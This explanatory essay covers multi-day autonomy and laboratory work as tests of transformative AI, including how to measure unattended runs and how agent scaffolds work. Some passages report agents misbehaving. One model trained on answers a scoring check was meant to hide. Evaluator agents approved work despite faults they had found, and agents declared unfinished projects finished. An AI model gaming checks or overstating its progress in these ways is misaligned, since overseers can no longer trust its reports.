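# Multi-day autonomy and independent laboratory work as tests of transformative AI

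## Where the two criteria come from

Transformative artificial intelligence is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers, grant-makers and AI companies use this term, and competing terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "powerful AI", for the point at which AI begins to reshape whole economies and the practice of science. They disagree about where that point lies and how to recognise it. Some definitions are based on AI's effects on the world, while others list what a system must be able to do. The more demanding lists require a system to have knowledge, carry out tasks lasting days or weeks without direction, and run physical experiments, especially in biology.

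The two criteria appear together in the definition of "powerful AI" that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay forecasts what AI might do for health, poverty and government in the five to ten years after powerful AI exists, so Amodei had to define the term. He prefers it to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, because he finds AGI imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction.

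### The six properties of powerful AI

Amodei pictures something close in form to the large language models of 2024, which learn from vast amounts of text and produce text in reply, though it might consist of several models working together. It has six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch.
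2. It has every means of working that a person at a computer has: text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments, and give people instructions or take them, all with more skill than the most capable humans.
3. It can take on tasks that need hours, days or weeks and do them autonomously, "in the way a smart employee would, asking for clarification as necessary".
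4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots or laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could design equipment for its own use.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where the physical world or other software holds it back.
6. The copies can pursue unrelated tasks or work together as human colleagues would.

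His summary is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The third property is the autonomy criterion and the fourth is the laboratory criterion.

Amodei compares the system to a smart employee, which makes the autonomy criterion less demanding than it first sounds. Employers give employees their tasks, so the system need not choose its own aims. Good employees also ask about ambiguous instructions, so a system that stops on the second day to ask which of two cell lines its user meant has not failed. It should, however, be able to work out the next step and notice when the work has gone wrong without someone supervising it. Amodei sets no limit on the number of questions, so a system could ask so many that its user ends up doing the planning.

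He also leaves open whether he means the days and weeks a task would take a person or the time it takes the system. At ten times human speed, a system could finish a forty-hour week's work in four hours, and at a hundred times, in 24 minutes. But it could also spend a week on an experiment that requires only a few minutes of its work, because the cells need time to grow.

The essay's fourth property mentions only laboratory equipment under computer control, but its chapter on biology uses a wider wording. There Amodei describes a "virtual biologist" that does everything biologists do, from designing and running experiments to inventing new methods of measurement, and complains that people think of AI as a tool for analysing data. The virtual biologist may control laboratory robots or simply tell humans which experiments to run, as a principal investigator (the scientist who heads a laboratory)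 tells graduate students. Under this wording, an ordinary laboratory with people at the benches would be enough.

Graduate students also contribute skill, however. They notice that a flask has turned cloudy, and they know which pipette drips. Amodei does not say how much of the skill may come from them. In a 2026 conversation, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss a stricter version of this arrangement. They describe a society in which people wearing head cameras and earpieces do unskilled physical work exactly as an AI directs. Lee expects this to become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. In a laboratory run this way, the person supplies movement and eyesight, and the system supplies all the biology. Anyone who credits a system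 with laboratory work done through human hands needs to know which arrangement was used.

The two criteria overlap in biology, where independent laboratory work can require multi-day autonomy. Many biology protocols (the written steps of an experiment, exact enough for a person or a robot to follow) include growing bacteria or other cells. That can take days or weeks, and Amodei sees no obvious way to speed it up. Experiments on animals can take months, and experiments on humans can take years. A system that runs even a simple cell experiment from start to finish therefore has to manage a task for several days, even if each step is easy.

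Anthropic (2025) later gave the US government a shorter version, in response to a White House request for ideas on an AI action plan. It keeps four properties and drops speed and the millions of copies. Both criteria remain, with changes. On long tasks, the system now seeks "clarification and feedback" like a highly capable employee, and it controls laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools "through digital connections". A judge using only the 2025 text would be more lenient about autonomy than one using the essay, because feedback covers more than clarification, and a manager who comments on a draft is doing part of the work. The judge would also be stricter about the laboratory, because the four properties leave out directing people.

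The company expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. In June 2026, Amodei still described powerful AI as a future development in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He thought it likely if scaling laws (the regular improvement of models as their computing power grows) held for "only a year or two longer".

### Definition by capability and definition by effect

Amodei defines powerful AI by capability, so in principle an examiner could confirm all six properties before the system had changed anything outside the test room. Transformative AI was originally defined by its effects. In the reference entry *Transformative AI* on the online forum LessWrong, AGI and superintelligence refer to abilities a system may have, while transformative AI refers to the system's effects on the economy, state power and human welfare. People were already thinking about AI's effects in 1965, when Herbert Simon,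 one of the founders of AI research, wrote about machines that could replace any human function in an organisation. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he treated the matter in purely economic terms.

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was deciding how much money and attention to give AI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) calls AI transformative if it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. By this definition, nobody could say that transformative AI had arrived until the transition was at least well under way. Open Philanthropy also published a note stressing that it had in mind a much larger change than people usually mean by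 a "4th industrial revolution".

Because the first definition left so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a second, which any one of three developments would satisfy:

- AI systems can perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems can do, unaided and at a cost similar to human wages, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of all wages.
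- A technology that is itself a form of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

This list mixes the two kinds of definition. The jobs test measures capability and price, so a system could pass it before any employer had bought it. The weapons test measures effect. The science test requires both the unaided ability and a later judgment of the resulting technology's place in history. Karnofsky concedes that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, though he thinks that whatever met the second would quite likely meet the first. He also explains that "unaided" describes what the systems could do. In practice, human scientists might keep working with them, and the two together might well be faster. Amodei, then a junior researcher, was one of the three technical advisers Karnofsky had talked to most about when such systems might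 arrive.

Five years later, Karnofsky narrowed the idea to science in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, which describes a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA. This is AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It may be one system or a collection, and it need not be as general as AGI. Karnofsky defined PASTA by its capability, which he chose for the effect he expected it to have. The scarcity of human minds limits the rate of new ideas, and systems that could both have ideas and make more copies of themselves would remove that limit.

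Laboratory work does not fit easily into this account. When Karnofsky imagines an AI learning to advance science as if it were playing a game, the moves he lists are downloading papers, adding notes to a file, writing designs and instructions for experiments, and designing manufacturing processes. An AI could do all of these with only a computer, but the definition covers all the human activities involved, and somebody has to carry the instructions out. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky later wrote that full automation was the weakest point of his argument, and he considered the objection that AI might automate only 99% of what research needs. Laboratory work is an obvious candidate for the remainder.

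Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy before METR, put a number on the definition by effect. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview by Filan (2021), she calls AI transformative if it makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Annual growth would rise from about 2.8% to about 32%. Statisticians could check this in the national accounts, but only after the growth had begun. Cotra left out what the software would look like because she wanted to avoid arguments over whether it would be a single program or whether it could love. She admits that this makes the definition less concrete.

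To make a forecast, she therefore still had to choose a capability, and she chose a "virtual human", a model that can do a remote worker's job about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as a person. She judged that this would be enough, and perhaps slightly more than enough, to transform the economy if many copies were working. The virtual human resembles Amodei's second property, but it doesn't require laboratory work, and an average remote worker is a much lower bar than the most capable people in the world.

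By 2026 Cotra had moved to different milestones, based on what would happen if the people left. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she calls AI "adequate" in a sector when output would no longer fall to zero without humans. Farming fails this test despite its machinery, because tractors would sit idle without people. AI reaches "parity" when removing it would slow the sector more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. She was unsure whether AI was adequate for AI research yet, but thought it was not, and expected teams of agents working alone to get stuck within weeks. People don't hand a field over to machines that can barely manage it, so the first adequate systems may go unnoticed. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether a laboratory could run on its own if a competent person is always in the room.

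An AI system's capabilities can precede its effects by years. A system could have all six of Amodei's properties while the economy grew at its usual rate. Amodei expects a lag because experiments, missing data and human institutions limit how fast AI can change things. In January 2026, Cotra made a related point about a further milestone, a population of AI systems that could maintain and reproduce itself if every human died. If AI had the skill to run power stations through robots but people still ran them, the milestone would not have been reached, because the AI had not been deployed to do the work. Anyone judging a single system before or shortly after its release can assess only its capabilities.

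Definitions based on capability often include autonomy. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Cotra quotes. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* has a table of AI levels in which systems that match experts at most tasks have "significant but limited autonomy", and only full AGI can do roughly all intellectual work autonomously. Amodei singles out laboratory work, but neither of these definitions does.

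### Knowing and doing

Suppose a biologist wants to find out whether a compound slows the growth of a line of human cancer cells. One AI system can answer any question about the experiment, such as what to feed the cells, how many to put in each well of a plate, which doses to try, and what to compare them with. A person then does the experiment. Another system gets the experiment done and produces measurements and a result that other scientists could rely on. The work takes place in a wet laboratory, where people or robots handle cells, liquids and chemicals rather than only data.

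The second system needs all the knowledge of the first, as well as tools. A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model that repeatedly uses a tool, receives the result and chooses its next step. Its scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. Without a scaffold, a model can explain how to operate the instrument that counts the cells but cannot switch it on.

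It also needs initiative, because nobody is asking it anything for most of the experiment. After a few days the cells crowd their flask, and somebody has to move them to fresh ones and order more nutrient when the supply runs low. A system that acts only when a user types a question will let the cells die, even though it could have explained how to keep them alive.

Memory becomes a problem over many days. A model's context window limits how much text it can take into account at once, and two weeks of notes, images and instrument readings may not fit. If the dose in one column of the plate was wrong on Tuesday, the system has to account for the error when it analyses the results the following Monday. In January 2026 Cotra named flexible long-term memory and learning on the job as abilities in which agents still lagged behind people. She thought this lag explained why agents succeeded less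 often on long, open-ended projects even as they surpassed human experts on tasks done in one go.

Errors do more damage in laboratory work than in conversation. A user can ignore a wrong answer and ask again, but a contaminated flask spoils every measurement that depends on it. The system has to notice the contamination, work out when it began, throw away the affected data and start again from a clean stock. It also has to judge when to stop, because a single run that shows slower growth proves little, while a tenth repeat of a clear result wastes money. Sometimes it should give up and tell the biologist that the compound will not dissolve.

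Laboratories have long used automated equipment to carry out large numbers of experiments, and it has been critical to genome sequencing and drug screening. But as Carnegie Mellon University notes, a human scientist typically still chooses the experiments. In a closed loop, the results of one experiment determine the next without a person choosing it. A robot that tests ten thousand compounds from a list makes none of the choices that Amodei expects of a virtual biologist.

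Even the knowledge may be incomplete, because textbooks leave out some of what skilled workers know. In a 2026 conversation with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, since thousands of people each know which settings keep one particular machine from going wrong. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on such unwritten skills because there is money in it, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Trial and error is harder to apply to cell culture than to software, because each failure can take days to detect.

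## Stating the autonomy criterion so that it can be tested

When a company announces that its agent worked for three days, it may be referring to any of three measures. Task difficulty is the working time a skilled person would need to do the task. Elapsed time is how long the run lasts by the clock. The unattended interval is the time between one intervention and the next, where an intervention is any human act during the run that changes its course, such as an answer, a correction, an approval, a restart or a repair. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others, so a judge has to know which one a claim refers to.

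### Difficulty, elapsed time and unattended time

The best-known measurements of long AI tasks cover only difficulty. METR, where Cotra works, publishes time horizons for leading models. A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, that a system finishes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this figure describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so a system that completes an eight-hour task in two hours may never have worked alone for more than two hours. Zhu and Cai (2026) add in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that human completion time doesn't show how long people can safely leave an agent unattended.

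METR also does not count a series of short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent that answers customer emails for a month may have a very long unattended interval, but the difficulty of its task, measured in human working time, is a few minutes.

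Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how far two of the measures can differ for similar systems. Anthropic timed how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. In early January 2026, only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes, while METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing the numbers directly, because its own measures elapsed time while METR's measures the difficulty of tasks.

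An agent can spend most of its elapsed time waiting. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time, until a person responds. An agent that asks a question at six in the evening and gets an answer at nine the next morning has gone fifteen hours without human contact but has done no work during that time.

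A long run can still involve frequent human input. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents develop a model that predicts how human cells respond when a gene's activity is turned down. The campaign lasted 34 days, but the longest stretch without a human message was about 21 hours, and the median gap between messages was about half an hour. Gaps of more than six hours still accounted for 74% of the agents' running time.

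*MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used computer simulations to study how zinc moves to the surface of copper alloys. Specialists who worked with the team estimated that an experienced researcher would need one to two months to do the work. The system took about two weeks. People intervened once to set the objective and 15 times afterwards, so the average gap between interventions was a little under a day. The system's autonomy could truthfully be described as months, based on the estimated human time, or as about a day, based on the average gap between interventions.

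A long run without intervention also means little if the work has gone wrong in the meantime. In the alloy study, one calculation restarted from a damaged file and looped without progress, but a simple check would have shown only that the processor was busy. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) defines "autonomy time" as the expected time a system can run without intervention before its output quality drops below a set floor. The paper models quality as a random walk with a downward drift. If quality starts *B* above the floor and falls by *μ* a day on average, the expected time is *B*/*μ* days. A system that starts at 95% correct, with a floor of 80%, and loses five percentage points a day would last three days on average. A judge will seldom know *μ*, and some failures are sudden, but the definition makes clear that someone has to check the work at the end of the interval.

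### Which human acts count

The number of interventions in Wang and colleagues' record depends heavily on the rule for counting them. The researcher sent 302 messages, of which 124 concerned administration or reporting. The other 178 were 34 status checks, 21 go-aheads, 32 decisions about submitting results for official scoring, 20 corrections, 29 research directions and 42 changes to the software that ran the agents. A status check changes nothing, so it is not an intervention. A go-ahead is an intervention if the agents would otherwise have stopped, which was the case for much of this campaign because each new run waited for the researcher's approval.

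Counting every contact prevents later arguments about how to categorise contacts, and it allows for the fact that even an innocent question can act as a hint. But it also penalises a system when its user asks something out of curiosity. Zhu and Cai consider it a mistake to treat every human intervention as evidence against a system's agency.

The number and length of messages don't measure how much they contributed. The steering messages had a median length of ten words. In one, the researcher pointed out that one of the six parts of the official score had been zero in every submission. The work that followed produced the largest gain of the campaign, about a third of the month's improvement. A judge should therefore read the messages as well as time them. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) separates how often people intervene from how many steps they perform, and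 records whether control returns to the agent. If a person takes over once and does the last forty steps, the frequency of intervention is low, but the agent hasn't finished the task.

Fei and colleagues propose discounting help that a system needs only once. They divide interventions into those that build the system's capability and those that each new run requires. Four of the 16 interventions were technical corrections that became reusable instructions and never had to be repeated, so they argue that only the other 12 reflect a continuing need for people. This is a reasonable way to forecast the next run, but the system needed those four corrections to finish this one, and a new problem may bring new failures. Wang and colleagues found that their system kept following simple operating rules after the researcher had stated them once, but did not retain judgments in the same way. The researcher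 asked 14 times for idle processors to be put to use, including four times after the system had built a tool for the purpose. It is safer to count one-time help in full, and to drop it only after the system has completed a later run without it.

The log has to cover everyone who could change the run, or some human work may not appear in it. Wang and colleagues counted one researcher's messages, but the developers also edited the software directly. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that people may take over less often while spending more time on demonstrations, audits and approvals.

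Answers to the system's own questions are the hardest acts to classify. Amodei's definition allows clarification, and a judge who penalised it would favour systems that guess. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous and considers this a safety property. But in Anthropic's sample, only 13% of the stops that Claude Code made on its own were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Another 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and a user who makes that choice is doing part of the planning. The other stops included requests for diagnostic information or test results (21%), for a password or other missing access (12%), and for approval (11%).

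Whether a human's answer counts as help should depend more on its content than on who started the exchange. A lenient judge can ignore an answer that supplies a fact or a permission only the user could give. An answer that supplies a plan, a diagnosis or a scientific judgment should count, even if the system asked for it.

### The task, the success rate, the scorer and the budget

Under Amodei's definition, a person may choose the task. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, lists identifying important questions among the things human scientists still do better than machines, and a judge interested in fully independent science might require a system to do this too. For Amodei's criterion, how the task is framed matters more than who chose it. Fei and colleagues gave their system an objective that specified the kinds of surface and the range of conditions to study, but left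 the method open. Wang and colleagues' agents began with a public competition, a defined score and seven datasets. A detailed brief can contain most of the planning, so the judge needs to see its full text and know how much time people spent preparing it.

The judge also has to set a success rate. METR reports the task lengths at which an agent's success rate is 50% and 80%. A rate of 50% may be enough when failures are obvious and do little harm, because the user can run the task again. It is much less useful when somebody has to inspect three days of work to find out whether the agent failed. The rate is also an average across tasks that can differ widely. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, near its time horizon, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

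One successful run shows only that success is possible. If a system succeeds in all of *n* independent attempts at comparable tasks, the result rules out, at the usual 95% confidence level, any true success rate *p* for which *p*ⁿ is below 0.05. Supporting a claim that the success rate is at least 50% therefore takes five successes in a row, while a claim of 80% takes 14 and a claim of 99% takes 299. If each run lasts three days, the 80% claim requires 42 machine days without a failure. Wang et al. and Fei et al. each report a single campaign. Failed starts should also be counted, since only about 10 of 37 launches in the cell campaign ran to their planned end.

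An automatic check is easy to run, repeatable and the same for every system, but it can pass work that isn't usable. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. Agents can also exploit flaws in the scoring. One model in the cell campaign trained on the answers that the local check was supposed to hide, and 11 later variants inherited the fault before the system discarded them.

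Human reviewers can judge the whole result, but they are slow and make mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran only generic checks. For a multi-day task, the best arrangement is an automatic check that the agent cannot see, followed by a review by an expert who doesn't know whether a person or a machine did the work.

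The budget also affects the result. METR limits time and tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, and checks whether the limit was too tight. A generous budget shows the most a system can do, while a budget equal to a person's wages shows whether anyone would use the system instead of that person. Amodei sets no price, but Karnofsky's test based on jobs requires costs similar to human wages. Wang and colleagues' campaign cost about $7,703. The first 56% of the improvement cost about $1,220, and after that each unit of improvement cost six times as much. A result reported without its cost is therefore little help in predicting how the system would compare under another budget.

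### What the published scales of autonomy measure

Scales of agent autonomy differ in what they measure. The scale in Morris and colleagues' 2023 paper on levels of AGI, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), measures how people and AI divide the work. It classifies AI by its role towards the user: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent. A consultant does substantial work only when a person calls on it, while a collaborator shares the goals and tasks as an equal. The scale sets no minimum duration, so an agent that acts alone for a minute could reach the top level.

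Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify autonomy by the user's role instead: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A user acting as consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and acts. An approver only removes obstacles, for example by providing a password or agreeing to a consequential action. An observer can watch and use an emergency switch, but cannot otherwise influence the run. Amodei's employee needs a user who is roughly an approver. Anthropic's 2025 version, which allows "clarification and feedback", would also permit a consultant.

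Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask permission before every step. An agent's autonomy level in ordinary use may therefore understate what it could do alone. They propose an "assisted evaluation" in which the agent first attempts the task without help. If it misses the required success rate, it tries again with a user who may approve or reject actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on with more involvement each time until it passes. The result is the least user involvement the agent needs to succeed. This is close to what a judge needs, though five rounds of a three-day task would take 15 days even without repeats.

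Other scales measure authority. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) treats carrying out a task, dividing it into parts and starting it as separate kinds of authority. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the highest level requires the AI to identify research objectives as well as pursue them. The model's developers rated their own work task by task. Running experiments reached the fourth level, while designing the architecture stayed at the second, so a single level for the whole project would have been misleading. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) measures how much responsibility an organisation is willing to accept for an agent, which may be far more or far less than the agent can handle.

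AI companies also describe the share of their research that AI does. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic placed more than 90% of its AI research and development at or above "AI collaborates" on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "AI collaborates" level, AI does large pieces of work under close human direction, so people could still be supervising it constantly. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Neither percentage measures how long AI works unattended.

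*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) does include durations of at least seven days at one level and at least 30 at the next. But it requires the system to improve itself, which Amodei's criterion does not. A judge can use Feng and colleagues' roles to describe the help a system received, but has to record the three durations separately.

### An invented run

In a hypothetical run, an agent receives published measurements of how 40 compounds affect a line of cancer cells. It has to find out which compounds slow the cells' growth and write a report that another laboratory could check. Experienced analysts estimate the task at 80 working hours. The user spends 90 minutes writing the brief, and the run then lasts 72 hours. An expert who doesn't know who wrote the report accepts it.

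| Hour | Human contact | Minutes | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| 6 | Status check: the user asks how far the work has got. | 2 | Ignore | Ignore |
| 14 | Answer: the agent has asked which of two similarly named cell lines the user means, and has kept working in the meantime. | 3 | Count | Ignore |
| 38 | Approval: the user agrees to extra computing. The agent asked at hour 30 and has been idle since. | 5 | Count | Ignore |
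| 52 | Correction: the user notices that the agent has treated failed measurements as zero growth. | 10 | Count | Count |
| 60 | Repair: the user clears a full disk and restarts the run. | 20 | Count | Count |

Both rules require an acceptable report and an unattended interval of at least 48 hours. Under the strict rule, the intervals last 14, 24, 14, 8 and 12 hours. The longest is 24 hours, so the run fails. Under the lenient rule, the intervals last 52, 8 and 12 hours, so the run passes.

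The five contacts took 40 minutes over three machine days, or about 13 minutes a day. If the judge excludes the eight idle hours, the figure is 15 minutes a day. If the judge keeps the idle hours and also counts the time spent on the brief, the figure is about 43 minutes a day.

Excluding the idle hours also changes the lenient verdict, because the 52-hour interval then contains only 44 hours of work and falls short of the requirement. This is the fairest reading of Amodei's criterion. The criterion allows the agent to ask questions, but we would not count the time an employee spends waiting for an answer as work. The user's correction also casts doubt on the interval, because if the agent made its mistake at hour 20, the interval includes 32 hours in which it failed to notice the fault.

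### A form for judging a claimed run

| Item | What to enter |
|---|---|
| System | Model, scaffold, tools and permissions; any changes during the run |
| Task | Full text of the brief; who chose the task; materials supplied; human minutes spent on preparation |
| Difficulty | Human working hours and how the judge estimated them; whether the task splits into independent pieces |
| Elapsed time | Start and end; hours spent waiting for people or out of action |
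| Human contacts | For each one: the time, the person, the minutes spent, what they said or did, and whether the system had asked |
| Longest unattended interval | Hours under the strict rule and under the lenient rule, with and without idle time |
| Human minutes per machine day | Total during the run, with and without preparation |
| Result | Who or what scored it, and against what standard; whether it would have passed without the corrections |
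| Attempts | Runs started, abandoned, failed and successful; the success rate required |
| Budget | Money, computing and tokens allowed and spent; the cost of a person doing the same task |
| Verdict | Pass or fail under each rule; the contact or assumption that accounts for any difference |

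## How an AI agent is kept working for days

How long an agent can work unattended depends on its scaffold as well as its model. The scaffold has to carry the work from one context window to the next, and a person or program must catch mistakes before later steps depend on them. Zhu and Cai cite coding agents whose performance changed substantially when developers redesigned the commands and feedback but kept the same model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, treats how to divide credit between model and scaffold as an open problem.

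### Carrying the work past one context window

An agent runs in a loop. On each turn, the scaffold sends the model the task, a list of tools and the record so far, then carries out the action the model chooses and adds the result to the record. Practical scaffolds add plans, spending limits, approval steps, retries and a rule for when to stop. According to *Long-running Agents*, an engineer's overview, the basic version takes an evening, a short script and a data file. Most of what Google and Anthropic have added makes the loop recoverable, secure and observable at scale.

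Once the record outgrows the context window, the scaffold can use compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary so that the same agent can continue. It can instead use a context reset, which starts a new agent with an empty window and a handoff note describing the state of the work and the next steps. With compaction, the summary may leave out a detail that the agent needs days later. After a reset, the new agent has only the note and the saved files to work from.

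*Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes how Anthropic used both methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early when it estimated that it was near the limit of its context window. Compaction did not fix this, so Anthropic relied on resets. It dropped them with the next model it used, Opus 4.5, which had largely stopped ending work early. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this case to show that scaffolds encode assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated. A result may therefore not hold if either the model or the scaffold changes.

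Agents can use notes and files as memory outside the context window. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a design in which a first agent writes a script to set up the software, starts a progress log and saves an initial version of the code. Later sessions work from these files because each would otherwise begin with no memory of the project. Anthropic had seen agents attempt too much at once, run out of context halfway and leave broken, undocumented code. Later sessions sometimes found a half-built project and declared it finished.

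An agent also has to decide what to record before it knows what it will need. Anthropic has a process called "dreaming" that helps Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes in it. Zhu and Cai distinguish between a saved conversation, a task record that an agent can resume from, and a learned skill. An agent with only the first two may still repeat its earlier mistakes.

### Dividing and checking the work

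A sub-agent is another copy of the same model, or a different one, that handles part of the job in its own context window. The main agent receives the result without all the text that went into producing it, and several sub-agents can work at once. Anthropic's 2026 scaffold divides the work among three agents. A planner expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would.

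In the first version, the generator built one feature at a time. Before writing any code, the generator agreed in writing with the evaluator on the criteria for finished work. There were 27 criteria for the level editor of a program for making video games. If any of the evaluator's scores fell below a fixed threshold, the generator received a list of faults and had to try again.

Anthropic used separate agents to do the work and to evaluate it because agents tend to praise their own work, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. But a separate evaluator can be lenient too. Early versions found real faults in the work, then gave reasons to approve it anyway. An engineer had to read the logs and revise the evaluator's instructions several times before its grades were reasonable.

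Anthropic gave the same one-sentence request for a game-making program to a single agent and to the full scaffold. The single agent's program looked sound, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The scaffold's program worked, although one level had a wall the player couldn't jump over. The scaffold's run took six hours and cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent's, according to First AI Movers' *Harness Design Is Becoming the Real Moat in AI Agents*. The comparison covers only one prompt, and the scaffold's three agents had a bigger budget as well as an evaluator, so it doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed.

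With the newer Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped dividing the work into features and moved the evaluation to the end. The generator worked coherently for more than two hours from a one-line request for a music production program. The evaluator then found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. It could not judge the music, because Claude cannot hear.

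Scaffolds also save checkpoints so that a run can return to an earlier state of the work. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) goes further by treating a long run as a series of changes to the state of the task and independently auditing each one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs and estimates that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

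Restoring an agent from a checkpoint doesn't undo what it has already done elsewhere. If it paid a supplier after the checkpoint, it may pay again. Ordinary software avoids this by recognising a repeated request, but a model writes the request afresh each time, so the second may not match the first.

Finally, the scaffold needs rules for when the agent should stop and when it should ask the user. A spending limit ends a run that is stuck, and a required set of tests prevents a run from ending too early. Another rule has the agent ask the user about decisions that only the user can make. Some scaffolds rely on a person to stop the run. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, kept a team of agents working with a loop that starts a new session whenever one ends and never stops on its own.

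### Some long runs

Scaffolds can turn many short sessions into a long run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Carlini describes how 16 copies of Opus 4.6, working on shared code, wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can execute. They produced 100,000 lines in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three families of processors. Even if all 16 agents worked around the clock, a session lasted only about 2.7 hours on average.

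Carlini did not actively intervene while the agents worked, but he had specified some aspects of the design beforehand. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) qualifies the claim of autonomy in its headline. Carlini stresses that the agents will solve whatever problem he gives them, so the tests that check their work must be nearly perfect. A compiler suits this approach because it is a verifiable task, meaning that software can check quickly and automatically whether it succeeded.

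Agents' work is harder to check when they run businesses. In late 2026, Andon Labs, which tests agents this way, had three models start five real businesses each. Each business received $1,000, a bank account, web hosting, email and the ability to start sub-agents, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The rules barred human help. All 15 businesses lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026). The five run by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first because it lost the least, $89 per business.

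Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data, according to the Chinese news report *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (新智元, 2026). Many businesses founded by people also lose money in their first 77 hours, so we can learn little from the losses alone. The ranking shows how misleading a single measure can be, since it placed an agent with no customers above one that had found eleven.

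Agents can also let most of a long run pass without working. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a 72-hour test in which each model had $300 and a computer. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the test, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row, leaving less than 32 hours for work.

| Run | Elapsed time | Task | Human role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
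| Compiler (Carlini) | Two weeks | Write a C compiler | Set the task, some of the design and the checks | Builds Linux |
| Game maker (Anthropic) | Six hours | Write a game-making program | One-sentence prompt; scaffold tuned beforehand | Playable, with faults |
| Music program (Anthropic) | About four hours | Write a music production program | One-line prompt; scaffold tuned beforehand | Core parts work; cost $124 |
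| Cell model (Wang and colleagues) | 34 days | Improve a model of cell responses | 302 messages | Large gain, much of it after human direction |
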